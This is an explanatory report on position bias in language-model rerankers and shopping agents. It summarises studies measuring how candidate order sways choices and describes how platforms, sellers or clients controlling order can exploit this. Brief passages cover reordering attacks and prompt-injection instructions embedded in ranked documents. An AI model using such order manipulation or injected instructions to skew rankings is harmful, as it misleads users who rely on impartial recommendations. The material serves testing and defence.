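# Position Bias in Language Models That Rank: How Candidate Order Can Be Exploited, Tested and Neutralised

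## How language models rank a list, and what position bias is

Language models now rank search results, products and answers. The usual method is to list the candidates in a prompt and ask the model to order them by merit. The ranking often changes when only the order of the candidates in the prompt changes. This dependence on input order is called position bias, and it lets anyone who can influence the order raise a candidate's rank without improving the candidate.

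In *A Cue's Hidden Price*, Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo (2026) asked language models to recommend one of two products. One pair was two wireless headphones, the Aeris ANC-700 and the Voltic Studio One, which both cost $129.99, had 4.4 stars from 4,400 ratings and offered up to 30 hours of battery life. Across the trials, Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model from Meta, recommended whichever product came first about 97% of the time.

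Position bias can also affect choices between options that aren't tied. Llama-3.1-8B still chose the first of two otherwise identical products at least half the time when it cost 80% more than the second, but this is an extreme case. GPT-4o stopped preferring the first product once the price gap reached about 1%.

### From catalogue to prompt

A bookshop's catalogue can hold millions of items, too many to fit in a prompt, so operators split the ranking into two stages. *Position Bias Undermines Preference Consistency in Listwise LLM-Based Reranking* (Bito, Ren and He, 2026) describes this setup as typical. First, a fast search or recommendation system, called the first-stage retriever, picks a few dozen candidates (Bito and colleagues test lists of 15, 25 and 50). A program then puts these in a prompt with an instruction and the user's query or history, and the language model reranks them.

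A program can get a ranking from the model in two common ways. It can have the model write the candidates' identifiers in order, such as "[4] > [1] > [7]", and parse the result. Or it can sort the candidates by the probability the model gives each identifier, without having the model write out the ranking.

When a language model writes out a ranking, it sometimes omits candidates. According to Qiao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-based Listwise Reranking under the Effect of Positional Bias*, the common repair is to append the missing ones at the end in the retriever's original order. Some of a ranker's dependence on input order can therefore come from this repair code rather than from the model.

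### Four ways to ask for a ranking

*A Setwise Approach for Effective and Highly Efficient Zero-shot Ranking* (Zhuang, Zhuang and colleagues, 2023) compares the formats in use and introduces another, setwise ranking. In the table, K is the number of candidates and k is the number of top places the operator wants filled. The sorting figures give growth rates, not exact counts.

| Format | What one call contains | Calls for K candidates | Can input order matter? |
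|---|---|---|---|
| Pointwise | One candidate, to score | K | No |
| Pairwise | Two candidates, to compare | K² − K for every pair in both orders; about k·log₂K (heap sort) or k·K (bubble sort) | Yes, within each call |
| Setwise | A small set of c candidates, to pick the best from | About k·log_c K (heap sort) or k·K/(c − 1) (bubble sort) | Yes, within each call |
| Listwise | The whole list, or a window of it, to put in order | 1 if the list fits; otherwise about K/s per pass, for a window that moves s places at a time | Yes, across the whole list |

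Ranking 100 candidates takes 100 model calls with the pointwise method and 9,900 when every pair is compared in both orders. A listwise ranker with a window of 20 candidates that moves ten places at a time needs nine calls.

Pointwise ranking is immune to order effects because each prompt contains only one candidate. Zhuang and colleagues found it efficient but poor at ranking. It also needs scores from separate prompts to be on a common scale. Letting the model compare candidates side by side tends to give better rankings, but it also makes order effects possible.

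Pairwise ranking shows the model two candidates at a time, so each prompt has only two slots. An operator who runs every pair in both orders sends the same set of prompts whatever order the candidates arrived in, so the final ranking can't depend on that order, except perhaps through the way the program breaks ties. A sorting algorithm needs far fewer model calls but loses this protection, because the starting order then determines which candidates are compared and which slot each one takes.

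Zhuang and colleagues report that setwise ranking gave consistent results however they arranged the initial list, whereas *SPD* (2026), a paper on a faster reranking method, notes that setwise ranking doesn't guarantee the same result for every order. Both can be right, because consistent results on the orders tested don't guarantee consistency on all of them, which matters when an adversary picks the order.

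Listwise ranking has the most slots, and on long lists it also puts candidates near the bottom at a disadvantage. The window starts at the bottom of the list and moves up. With 100 candidates, a window of 20 and a step of ten, a candidate in 95th place must finish in the upper half of eight windows in a row to reach the final one, while a candidate in fifth place appears only in the final one. If the model made no mistakes, the ten best candidates would reach the top from anywhere. Because it does make mistakes, a candidate that starts lower has more chances to be wrongly left behind.

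### A set has no order, but a prompt must have one

A choice between the Aeris and the Voltic is the same whichever is named first. The candidates form a set, which has no order. But language models take sequences as input, so, as *Set-LLM* (2025) points out, someone has to put the candidates in some order. Two candidates can be ordered in two ways, ten in 3,628,800 ways, and 25 in about 1.6 × 10²⁵ ways. Each order is an equally faithful way to pose the question.

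In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025) showed shopping agents a mock shop page with eight products in shuffled places. They estimated that a product Claude Sonnet 4 would choose 4.5% of the time in the bottom right corner would be chosen about five times as often in the middle of the top row. Position effects remained when they replaced the page with a plain text list in JSON, a standard data format.

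Liu, Go and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Order Sensitivity in Decision Models*, give an exact statement of what a ranker without this flaw would do. Write x for the question, a for any one of the options, and π and π′ for any two orders of the same options. The model is order-invariant if

p(a | x, π) = p(a | x, π′)

for every option and every pair of orders. In words, reshuffling leaves each option's probability exactly where it was. A weaker and more practical requirement is that the winning option stays the same, even if the probabilities move a little.

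A ranker has position bias if a candidate's output rank, or its chance of being chosen, depends on its place in the input order while its content stays fixed. A primacy effect favours candidates near the start of the input, and a recency effect favours those near the end. Some models favour places in between. Bito and colleagues give a baseline for a ranker with no position bias. If a tester shuffles K candidates at random, the ranker should put the candidate from each input place into the top k with probability k/K. With 25 candidates and a top five, that is 20% for every place.

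A bias towards early candidates may help in ordinary use, because the retriever usually puts the highest-scoring candidates first, so an early position is real evidence of relevance. Qiao and colleagues trained a reranker to depend less on position. It did slightly worse than a competing model when the relevant passage was in one of the first three positions, and better when the passage came later. But the bias is only as reliable as the order of the list, and it persists when that order comes from a source other than the retriever.

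### How place gets into a score

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It represents each token as a long list of numbers and revises those numbers in a series of layers. In each layer, a mechanism called attention updates each token's numbers using information from other tokens. Most current models use causal attention, in which this information can come only from the token itself and the tokens before it.

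In the headphones example, the model processes the first product without any information about the second, while the numbers it computes for the second depend partly on the first. The model answers at the end of the prompt, where it can use information about both products, but it has already processed them differently.

In *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025) analysed how causal attention favours early tokens over many layers. An early token influences later ones both directly and through every token in between, so its influence builds up with depth. In their idealised network, which has causal attention and no other information about position, the first token's share of the influence approaches 100% as the number of layers grows, whatever the text means.

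Real models also have position encoding, which marks where each token is in the text. The common kind, rotary position encoding (RoPE), rotates the numbers representing a token by an angle proportional to its position, so that the attention between two tokens depends on the distance between them and tends to fade as that distance grows. Since the answer comes at the end, this fading helps the last candidates, while the build-up over layers helps the first. Wu and colleagues describe a trade-off between the two effects. Their theory gives good reason to expect that position will matter, but it doesn't establish which position a given model will favour.

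An experiment in *Ranked by Position* (Zhang, Cheng and Chen, 2026) supports this account. It compared two rerankers trained with the same data, loss and scoring function. One was an ordinary causal model. The other used a design from *One Pass, Any Order* (Bito, Ren and He, 2026), which blocks attention between candidates and gives them all the same position numbers. The researchers moved an irrelevant film through all 25 input places. Its average output rank varied by 3.09 places in the causal model and by 0.06 in the other.

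Training is another source of position bias. Qiao and colleagues found that in a widely used training dataset, relevant passages appear disproportionately near the top of the input. A model trained on such data can learn to treat an early position as a sign of relevance.

### Three things that "position" can mean

In this report, position means a candidate's place in the list, which is easily confused with the place of a sentence inside one candidate. Yin, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied the second kind in *The Vulnerability of LLM Rankers to Prompt Injection Attacks*. They put manipulative instructions at the front or the back of a document and found that the placement affected how well the instructions worked. Whoever writes a document controls this kind of position, even when the order of the documents is fixed.

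A preference for a label is different from a preference for a position. Many prompts mark the candidates "A" and "B", or "1" and "2", and ask for a label as the answer. A model may favour "A" whichever candidate it marks. Programs usually assign labels in order, so "A" nearly always comes first, and the two preferences produce the same results. In the headphone test, the labels "Left" and "Right" were tied to the slots, so the 97% may include some preference for the word "Left". A tester can separate the two preferences by swapping the labels while leaving the products where they are.

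Labels can also undo a fix for position bias. *Order-Independence Without Fine Tuning* (2024) describes a way to process options so that their order cannot affect the result, but warns that numbering the options removes this guarantee because the numbers imply an order.

### Bias, noise and when it becomes a security matter

Language models often pick their words partly at random, so the same prompt can produce different answers on different runs. This randomness is different from position bias, but a test that only counts wins per product can miss the difference. If one model chooses between the two headphones at random and another always chooses the first one listed, each product will win about half the time under either model, provided the tester uses both orders equally often. Counting wins per slot distinguishes the models, because the first slot wins about half the time with the first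 model and every time with the second.

In their paper on preference consistency, Bito and colleagues removed the randomness by reading rankings from the model's probabilities, which makes the output fixed for a given prompt. The rankings still changed when they shuffled the candidates. Another approach is to measure both the randomness and the effect of order. *Do System One Decisions Add Up?* (2026) tested Jev, a commercial model that returns a probability for each option instead of text. On three datasets, reordering the options moved those probabilities by an average of 0.168, 0.062 and 0.069, on a scale from 0 (no change) to 1. Repeating a request moved them by 0.042, 0.017 and 0.016. The reordering figures come from only 30 examples per dataset, but reordering had the larger effect on all three.

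Order doesn't always matter this much. *Maya a1* (2026) reports a test in which a 31-billion-parameter language model sorted short texts into three or five categories. Rotating the options changed its answer on between 0% and 2.4% of items. These items were easy, with accuracy above 96%. Position has little effect when one option is clearly right, but rankers often have to choose between closely matched candidates.

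In many settings, position bias is only a quality problem. If a company ranks its own documents for its own staff and nobody gains from the result, the bias just reduces accuracy. It becomes a security problem when someone with a stake in the result can influence the order in which the model sees the candidates, such as a marketplace arranging its listings or a client submitting an already ordered list to a ranking service. If the model consistently favours certain positions, they can learn which ones and place their preferred candidates there, which they couldn't do reliably if the bias were random noise. A filter that inspects the candidates' text won't detect this, because the text hasn't changed.

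## Which positions models favour, and by how much

The favoured position varies with the model and even its version, how the candidates are laid out, and what the user asked for. Tests have found it at the very front of the list, just after the front, in the early middle and towards the end.

### Two film rerankers, two different curves

A tester can look for the favoured input position by drawing a position curve, which plots a candidate's average output rank at each input position. The curve is flat if the ranker has no position bias.

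Zhang and colleagues plotted this curve for a film reranker they made by fine-tuning the small open model Llama-3.2-3B on MovieLens-32M, a public collection of 32 million film ratings. Irrelevant films ranked highest when placed in the early middle of the 25-film input list, and lower when placed first or near the end. The best and worst positions differed by 3.09 output ranks, about an eighth of the 24 ranks a film can move. A gain of that size could lift a film that belongs in eighth place into the top five, but it would not usefully help one that belongs in 20th.

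The same researchers compared moving a film with rewriting its text. Inserting the top genre from the user's history into the text raised the film by 0.33 places on average. Leaving the text alone and moving the film to a favourable position in the candidate list raised it by 1.86. Position therefore had a larger effect than a plain signal that the user might like the film. This isn't evidence that position generally outweighs content, because the edit was crude and someone who set out to write persuasive text could probably do much better.

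Bito and colleagues used the same film ratings and the instruction-tuned version of the same model, but found the opposite trend. Candidates placed early in the input reached the top five less often than those placed later, whether the list had 15, 25 or 50 candidates. Candidates at the very front did poorly in both experiments, but those at the end did well in this one and badly in the other.

Several differences between the experiments could account for this. Zhang and colleagues trained their model for the task, while Bito and colleagues used theirs as released. Bito and colleagues scored each candidate by the probability of its identifier, whereas Zhang and colleagues used the average log-probability of the words in the candidate's own text. Their model therefore scores the first film with only the user's history before it, and the last film with 24 other films before it as well. One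 group built its lists from the retriever's top suggestions, while the other inserted relevant films at random places and filled the gaps from the catalogue. Zhang's curve also covers only irrelevant films, while Bito's covers every candidate.

Neither experiment varied these things one at a time, so it's unclear which of them reversed the curve. A position curve describes a whole ranker, including its training, prompt and scoring code, so two companies running the same base model may have opposite curves.

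### Eight products on a page

Allouah and colleagues measured individual slots in much more detail. In their mock shop, ACES (Agentic e-Commerce Simulator), each trial gave the agent a screenshot of eight products of one kind, such as mousepads or toothpaste, in two rows of four. The agent had to buy one for a typical person with no particular requirements.

Before each trial, a program shuffled the products, multiplied each price and each review count by a random factor, and moved each star rating up or down. It then assigned three kinds of tag at random: "Sponsored", "Overall Pick" and a notice that only a few were left. Because the order was random, a good product was no more likely to land in the top row than a bad one, so any advantage of the top row comes from the slot itself. Because the prices also varied, the researchers could work out how much money a slot was worth. Each model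 made just under 4,000 usable choices.

To turn those choices into numbers, they fitted a conditional logit model, a standard tool for studying how consumers choose. It gives each product j on the page a utility, which is a score for how attractive it is:

U_j = row effect + column effect + tag effects + β₁ ln(price_j) + β₂ rating_j + β₃ ln(reviews_j) + θ_j

Here θ_j covers everything about the product that stays the same from trial to trial, such as its brand. The chance that the agent picks product j is then

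P(j) = exp(U_j) / [exp(U_1) + … + exp(U_8)]

Fitting the model means finding the effects that best account for the agent's choices. Each row effect measures how much better or worse a product does in that row than in the bottom row, and column effects are measured against the right-hand column in the same way.

For Claude Sonnet 4, the top row adds 1.224. The four columns, from left to right, add −0.297, 0.557, 0.416 and 0. Now suppose that all eight products are identical, so that only the slot matters:

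- The bottom right slot has a utility of 0, and exp(0) = 1.
- The top left slot has 1.224 − 0.297 = 0.927, and exp(0.927) ≈ 2.53.
- The second slot of the top row has 1.224 + 0.557 = 1.781, and exp(1.781) ≈ 5.94.

The values for all eight slots add up to about 22.0, so the bottom right slot, with a value of 1, gets 1/22.0, or 4.5%, of the choices. The top left slot gets 11.5%, and the second slot of the top row gets 27%. With no position bias, every slot would get 12.5%.

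The same sum for all three models in the experiment gives this table:

| Slot | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top row, first from left | 11.5% | 37.4% | 13.1% |
| Top row, second | 27.0% | 12.4% | 8.1% |
| Top row, third | 23.4% | 12.0% | 20.1% |
| Top row, fourth | 15.4% | 12.2% | 17.1% |
| Bottom row, first from left | 3.4% | 13.1% | 9.3% |
| Bottom row, second | 7.9% | 4.4% | 5.8% |
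| Bottom row, third | 6.9% | 4.2% | 14.3% |
| Bottom row, fourth | 4.5% | 4.3% | 12.1% |

All three models favour the top row, but they favour different columns. GPT-4.1 strongly favours the left-hand column, Claude the two in the middle, and Gemini the two on the right. The best slot for Claude is below average for Gemini, so a seller who paid for that slot after testing on Claude would do worse than chance with customers who shop through Gemini.

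The fitted model behind these percentages adds a row effect to a column effect, so it can't represent an effect specific to a single slot. If Claude favoured only the third slot of the top row, the estimates would spread that preference over the whole row and column.

The same coefficients give the slot's value in money. For Claude Sonnet 4, the effect of log price is −1.623, so the top row's coefficient of 1.224 offsets multiplying the price by exp(1.224/1.623), or about 2.13. A seller who moved from the bottom row to the top could therefore charge 113% more without losing sales. The figure is 91% for GPT-4.1 and 17% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. An extra 0.1 on the star rating offsets a price rise of 35% for Claude, 67% for GPT-4.1 and 28% for Gemini, so the move to the top row was worth more than that rating increase for Claude and GPT-4.1, but less for Gemini.

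It is unclear how far this applies to rankers. The agent picks one winner, so the results cover only first place, not second to eighth. It also looks at a picture of a web page, while most rerankers read text.

### The same products as a text list

The text-only version of the experiment by Allouah and colleagues is much closer to what a listwise ranker sees. The agent read the eight products in JSON and returned the number of the one it wanted, with a brief reason. With identical products, the fitted coefficients imply these shares:

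| Place in the list | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30.2% | 27.4% | 16.5% |
| 2 | 15.9% | 10.5% | 14.3% |
| 3 | 15.7% | 12.7% | 21.9% |
| 4 | 11.3% | 8.1% | 7.6% |
| 5 | 9.5% | 12.8% | 9.5% |
| 6 | 8.0% | 11.2% | 8.9% |
| 7 | 5.2% | 8.0% | 10.2% |
| 8 | 4.1% | 9.3% | 11.1% |

Claude's preference falls steadily from the top of the list to the bottom, and first place gets more than seven times the share of last place. GPT-4.1 strongly favours first place, and its preference then declines unevenly, with small rises at places three and five. Gemini favours third place most. The Gemini figures are the least certain because they come from only 100 trials per product category instead of 500, and only third place can be reliably distinguished from last place.

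Claude Sonnet 4's position bias also depends on the layout. The first product in reading order gets 30% of the model's choices when it is at the top of a list, but 11.5%, slightly less than an equal share, when it is at the top left of a page. An operator who tests a shopping agent on screenshots and then switches to a product feed therefore has to test again.

Paid placement can also backfire in the text list. Shops often sell prominent slots to advertisers and mark them as sponsored, and this tag lowers a product's odds with all three models. On the page, the effect is mild for Claude and GPT-4.1, so a sponsored product in the top row still does much better than an untagged one in the bottom row. In the text list, GPT-4.1's penalty for the tag is 1.815, while first place adds only 1.078, so a sponsored product at the top has about half the odds of an identical untagged product at the bottom.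 Claude's penalty in the list is 0.673 against a gain of 2.010 for first place, so the sponsored product still has the better odds.

### A new version can reverse the preference

While Allouah and colleagues were writing up their work, Google replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash Preview, one of the models in the experiment, with Gemini 2.5 Flash. The researchers reran part of the experiment on the replacement. The preview version slightly favoured the bottom row, with a top-row coefficient of −0.071, while the replacement favoured the top row, with a coefficient of 0.586. If an agent would choose a product 10% of the time in the bottom row, moving it to the top row would have lowered its chance to about 9.4% under the preview and raised it to about 16.6% under the replacement.

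A model's position preference can also change while its name stays the same. Between two runs of the page experiment, in early August and late September 2025, Gemini 2.5 Flash's top-row coefficient rose from 0.344 to 0.659, a statistically significant increase. Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1 hardly changed. For a model used through an API, a position curve measured in one quarter may therefore no longer hold in the next.

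In the project's later work on newer models (Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.1 and a preview of Gemini 3 Pro), Allouah and colleagues again report that position effects differ from model to model, so a shop can't assume that every agent favours its top-ranked slot. They also found that agents had become better over time at simple tasks with one clearly best choice, but that strong position biases persisted.

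These results should worry attackers as well as defenders. An attacker who has found the best slot for one model may be pushing products into a bad slot after the next update. But an attacker who can run queries can measure again, and will have more reason to do so than an operator who assumes the favoured slot is already known.

### When the effect is small

Position matters less when the request states a specific preference. Allouah and colleagues tested two versions of the text-list prompt. Both told the agent to disregard position, and one also said that the user was price sensitive. Adding that sentence reduced GPT-4.1's coefficient for first place from 0.743 to 0.044, which is indistinguishable from zero, although a few lower places still did slightly worse than the last one. Claude Sonnet 4's coefficient fell from 1.947 to 1.150, which still gave first place about three times the odds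 of last place.

When the request mentioned price, Gemini 2.5 Flash's top-row coefficient went from 0.420 to −0.206, so its favoured row on the page switched from top to bottom. A tester who uses only vague requests will tend to overstate the bias that users with specific needs encounter, and may even get its direction wrong. It is therefore sensible to test with queries taken from real traffic.

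The effect also looks more modest when models are compared with people. *Does Rank Still Matter?* (Wadi and Ma, 2026) compared five language models with field data on human shoppers, over 7,000 sessions and with different amounts of reasoning. The agents searched more extensively than people. Both were less likely to look at lower-ranked listings, but the drop was smaller for the agents. A low position hurts a seller less if the agent opens most of the listings.

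This finding is good news for shops with browsing agents but is less relevant to rerankers. It concerns inspection, the step in which an agent decides which listings to open. A listwise reranker has no such step, because the program has already put every candidate's text in the prompt. Any bias arises later, when the reranker weighs the candidates. Also, an effect smaller than the one in people could still be large. Human shoppers pay a great deal of attention to rank, which is why sellers compete so hard for the top of a results page.

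Wadi and Ma found that the agents were least likely to inspect listings in the middle of the page, a pattern absent from the human data. Together with the overall decline, this suggests that the likelihood of inspection falls from the top of the page and then partly recovers towards the bottom.

Researchers call this pattern "lost in the middle", after a 2024 paper by Nelson Liu, Kevin Lin and colleagues, which found that language models used information at the start and end of a long input better than information in the middle. The evidence from ranking doesn't support treating this as a rule, though it's probably the best-known fact about position in language models. The film reranker of Zhang and colleagues favoured candidates in the early middle, and Claude Sonnet 4's preference in the text list declines from top to bottom. Finding a passage that answers a question is a different task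 from choosing among eight toothpastes, and there's no strong reason to expect position to affect both in the same way.

### Why the patterns differ

The best evidence on what causes position bias concerns the model's architecture. When Zhang and colleagues changed only how the model handles attention between candidates and their positions, the curve of preference by position became almost flat. This is close to a controlled experiment. It shows that the bias depends on some route through which a candidate's position can affect its score, and that closing this route nearly removes the bias.

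They also tested a reranker built on T5, an older kind of model whose encoder reads text in both directions, so its representation of early candidates can reflect later ones. Its best and worst places differed by 0.71 ranks, far less than for the causal model. The T5 reranker also had a different base model, training loss and scoring method, and the researchers decline to credit the reduction to two-way reading alone.

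Architecture can't explain the direction of the bias, though. The film rerankers with opposite curves both came from Llama-3.2-3B, and Claude Sonnet 4 favours different positions on a page than in a list. Wu and colleagues' theory allows for this because it doesn't specify whether the pull towards the start or the end is stronger in a given model.

Training may well determine which positions a model favours. The skewed training set that Qiao and colleagues examined could make a model favour early positions. The reversal between the two versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash also fits this explanation, but it is weak evidence because outsiders can't see what changed between them.

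In the film experiment, Zhang and colleagues inserted the relevant films at random positions, so a film's position did not predict its relevance. The trained reranker's curve still had a range of three ranks. At least in that case, the bias didn't come from a pattern in the reranking data. It could have come from the much larger body of text on which Meta first trained the model, and the 500 further training steps may have been too few to remove it.

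A third explanation is that models rely on position when the content gives them little information. In experiments by Zhang and colleagues, reordering attacks succeeded about four times as often on Amazon books as on films. The film data includes structured descriptions, while the Amazon data is so sparse that the first-stage retriever's top 100 suggestions included the item a customer went on to choose only about 1.3% of the time. The researchers suggest that position becomes a stronger cue when content is weak, but they call this an association, since books and films differ in many other ways.

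In *rank signal recipe*, the search-optimisation firm Dejan had Gemini 3.6 Flash choose which of two web pages to use as a source, and the model again favoured the first. When the pages came from unrelated businesses, it chose the first 92.4% of the time with step-by-step reasoning and 74.7% without. When the pages were identical except for one edit, it did so 69.0% of the time with reasoning and 66.8% without. Dejan's explanation for the stronger bias with unrelated pages is that they offer no basis for comparison, whereas a single edit does. But the unrelated pages were also full-length, so the length of the text may have contributed.

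In the edited pairs, the model picked the same page in both orders 60 times out of 60 for two of the edits. For another two, which had only a weak effect on the choice, it did so 8 and 14 times out of 60. Random choice would have produced the same page in both orders about 30 times, so rates this low mean that position decided most of the choices. This is what the weak-content explanation predicts, though the result comes from one model with one prompt, tested by a firm with a commercial interest in the subject.

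Bito and colleagues' results fit this explanation less well. They also compared films with Amazon books, and used Kendall's tau to measure how similar a model's rankings were when the candidates were reshuffled. Tau runs from 1 for identical rankings to −1 for reversed ones. All three models they tested were slightly more stable on books, with values of 0.62 to 0.70, against 0.58 to 0.64 on films. If sparse book data made models rely more on position, the book rankings should have been less stable. The models had no extra training for the task, which may be why they behaved differently from Zhang and colleagues' rerankers. A catalogue with rich descriptions is therefore not necessarily safe, nor is a sparse one necessarily the worst case.

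The weak-content explanation, even where it holds, accounts only for the size of the bias. A vague product description may make a model rely more on position, but it doesn't determine whether the model favours the front of the list or the back.

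## Finding out who controls the order

A favoured position only helps someone who can get a candidate into it. To find out who can, an operator can follow a few candidates from their source to the prompt and record their place after every step. In a hotel-booking agent, for example, hotels supply their details to a travel site. The site's search engine picks a few dozen for the traveller's request, an advertising system may move some of them up, and a program trims the list and writes it into the prompt. At each step the operator asks:

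- Who can change a candidate's place here, either directly or by changing something the step sorts by?
- Can they see what the model then chose?
- Can they try again with a different order?

A hotel that can buy a higher place but never learns what the agents book has to guess which place to buy. If it can see the results, it doesn't have to guess, and if it can try repeatedly, a small chance of success can become a large one. For example, if a random order puts a candidate in the top five 2% of the time, someone who can try 50 independent orders and keep the best has a 64% chance (1 − 0.98⁵⁰) of getting it there.

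Shuffling the list just before it goes into the prompt prevents anyone earlier in the chain from controlling the order. The model still favours certain positions, but candidates are now assigned to them at random. Someone could still resend the same request until a favourable order comes up, so the service should also return its first answer whenever a request is repeated.

### A client that submits the list

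A client that sends an already ordered list to a ranking service has the most direct control over the order. Suppose a comparison site sends 25 insurers to the service and publishes the result as an independent ranking. The site sets the input order, sees the output and can send the list again. It doesn't need to know which positions the model favours, because it can try random orders and publish a ranking that suits a partner.

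Zhang and colleagues assumed a client of this kind in their experiments on reordering attacks. They say the assumption fits less well when the operator assembles the list itself or hides how it does so. The people with a motive to change the order there usually have only indirect control over it.

### A seller that climbs the first-stage ranking

If the reranker receives candidates in the retriever's order, a seller that ranks higher in the first search also appears earlier in the prompt. Companies already spend heavily to rank higher in searches. *Ranking Manipulation for Conversational Search Engines* (Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues, 2024) cites an estimate that the search-optimisation industry is worth more than $80 billion.

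They also tested whether appearing earlier in the prompt helps a product get recommended. They collected manufacturers' web pages for eight brands of each of 50 kinds of product, then gave language models all eight pages for a kind of product in random order and asked for recommendations. Another model rewrote the pages so that each brand's text could describe any other brand's product. This let them separate the effects of the brand name, the text and the page's position in the prompt.

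All the models tended to mention a product earlier in their answers when its page came earlier in the prompt. The researchers measured each influence with an F-statistic, which compares variation between groups with variation within them and is about 1 when the grouping makes no difference. For position, the open model Mixtral 8x22 had a median F-statistic of about 127 across the product categories.

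This is evidence for only half of the route. The researchers shuffled the pages themselves, so the experiment doesn't show how much of a gain in a real first search would carry through to the final answer. The models tested are also from 2024 or earlier.

Sellers who use this route get poor feedback. They can usually see their own search rank and sales, but not the prompt. The effects of their changes are also hard to interpret, because the reranker reads the same text that raises a page in the first search. If a candidate rises after a rewrite, the operator can test the new text in the old position to see whether the wording or the position made the difference.

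### A platform that assigns the slots

A marketplace decides the order of its listings and may sell the best places. How much that order influences an AI buyer depends on the model the buyer runs on.

Kireyev (2026), in *PriceBench*, gave 28 language models 3,600 hotel-booking tasks based on 179 real hotels in New York. Each task offered two or three hotels, and each model saw it twice, with two of the hotels swapped the second time. A model that ignored order would pick the earlier of those two half the time. Five small open models nearly always picked it:

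| Model | Picked the earlier hotel |
|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 88.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 88.2% |
| Qwen3 0.6B | 98.5% |
| Mistral 7B | 99.5% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 100.0% |

Kireyev concludes that a platform controlling the order controls 88% to 100% of these models' bookings. The lower figure slightly overstates the platform's power. Llama 3.1 8B chooses a typical hotel about 88% of the time when it is listed first and 12% when it is listed second. Moving the hotel from second to first therefore raises its chance of being chosen by about 76 percentage points, which is still a large effect without a discount or a better room.

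The other 23 models' choices, including those of GPT-5.4 and Claude Haiku 4.5, depended more on the hotels themselves, though order still influenced some of these models. Mistral-Nemo 12B picked the earlier hotel 80.7% of the time. The larger Gemma3 models and Llama 3.2 3B did so between 56% and 66% of the time, and the larger Qwen3 models about 20% of the time. If customers used these Qwen3 models, a platform that sold hotels the first of two places would be selling them the worse one.

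With a longer list of five hotels, Llama 3.1 8B still picked the first one 61.2% of the time and Mistral-Nemo 55.5%. The less position-driven models in the same test picked it between 2% and 10% of the time, below the 20% that an even spread would give.

Small models are more at risk, but size isn't the only factor. Two models with eight billion parameters almost always chose the first hotel, while one with three billion didn't. An operator who switches to a smaller model to save money should repeat the order test first. Otherwise the switch may give the platform new control over purchases.

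### What the first slot is worth

A choice rate can't exceed 100%, so if two models both pick the first product every time, the rate can't show which of them would switch to a rival product for a small discount. Buecheler and colleagues avoid this problem by expressing an advantage as a price. They take two matched products, give one an advantage, and raise its price in steps until the model chooses it only half the time. The premium at that point is the advantage's price-equivalent.

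In symbols, let S(g) be the share of choices that go to the favoured product when it costs a fraction g more than the other. Then

price-equivalent = the smallest g for which S(g) ≤ ½

The researchers estimate this point by drawing a straight line between the results at the tested prices on either side of it. If a product won 70% of choices at a 10% premium and 40% at a 20% premium, the line would cross 50% at a premium of 16.7%.

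The advantage can be a sentence such as a best-seller claim, and the tester then puts the product with that sentence in each slot equally often. To measure how much the slot itself is worth in money, the researchers used two identical products with no added sentences and raised the price of the one in the first slot. The last column of the table comes from the same test and shows how often each model chose the product that cost 10% more, averaged over both slots.

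| Model | Price-equivalent of the first slot | On headphones costing $129.99 | Chose the dearer product at +10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1.0% | $1.30 | 1% |
| Claude Sonnet | 1.2% | $1.56 | 1% |
| Claude Haiku | 1.9% | $2.47 | 18% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 3.2% | $4.16 | 0% |
| GPT-4o mini | 14.0% | $18.20 | 35% |
| Nova Micro | At least 80% | At least $104 | 44% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | At least 80% | At least $104 | 50% |

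At equal prices, all seven models chose the first slot almost every time. Counting only those choices would make GPT-4o and Nova Micro look about equally biased, but a small discount on another option changes GPT-4o's choice, while even a very large one doesn't change Nova Micro's.

In a simple choice model, the price-equivalent of an advantage is δ/λ, where δ is the pull of the advantage and λ is the language model's sensitivity to price. A low figure can therefore come from a weak pull or from high sensitivity to price. GPT-4o is clearly very sensitive to price. It favours the first slot when options are otherwise tied, but a small price difference is enough to override that preference.

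The exact figures are uncertain. The smallest price rise in the published results is 2%, and GPT-4o had almost stopped choosing the more expensive product at that point. GPT-4o's figure of 1.0% is therefore roughly the midpoint between two tested prices. With only six product pairs, some of the ranges are also wide, at 8.8% to 21.0% for GPT-4o mini and 1.2% to 11.0% for Claude Haiku.

These prices are hard to reconcile with the ACES experiment, in which moving a product to the top row offset a 113% price rise when Claude Sonnet 4 was choosing. The most likely explanation is that the products in that shop differed in brand, rating and number of reviews, so a lower price didn't make one of them clearly the better deal. Here the products were identical, so the cheaper one was the obvious choice. A slot is probably worth most where candidates are hard to compare, so operators should price slots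 using their own candidates.

The models were also old when the study appeared in October 2026. OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024, and Meta released Llama-3.1-8B two months later. Repeating the test on a current model is easy and would give a better guide than these figures. The result helps to judge motive, because a seller has a reason to pay for the first slot when it costs less than the discount it replaces.

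### When a platform and its sellers both learn

The platform controls the order, while the sellers control the text. In *Vertical tacit collusion in AI-mediated markets*, Affonso (2026) studies what happens when both learn by trial and error what makes money. The title refers to a platform and its sellers coming to exploit the same weakness in a buyer's agent without any agreement to do so.

The study simulates one platform, six sellers and one shopping agent. The platform chooses how much weight its ranking gives to quality and to sellers' bids. The sellers choose how much to bid and how aggressively to write their product descriptions. Over 20,000 rounds, a standard learning algorithm steers each of them towards the choices that have earned it more.

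Affonso measures how well buyers do as the quality of the product they get minus its price. Compared with a market that ranks by quality and has honest descriptions, this measure fell by 27.0% when only the platform learned and rose by 9.6% when only the sellers did. The two effects add up to a fall of 17.4%, but when both learned together the fall was 37.1%. Affonso's explanation is that the platform decides which products get the favoured places, and persuasive descriptions then work better in those places.

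No language model took part in the simulation. The shopping agent is a formula that scores each product as

0.15 × quality − 0.30 × price + bonuses

and is more likely to choose products with higher scores. First place earns a bonus of 1.30, and second and third place earn 0.90. There are further bonuses for badges, persuasive text and decoy products.

These values make position matter far more than merit, although Affonso calls them conservative. Without the bonuses, the best product scores only 0.054 more than the worst, and the bonus for first place is about 24 times that difference. The bonus also offsets a price rise of about 4.3 (1.30/0.30), which is almost nine times the price of the most expensive product (0.49) and far above the 113% from the ACES experiment.

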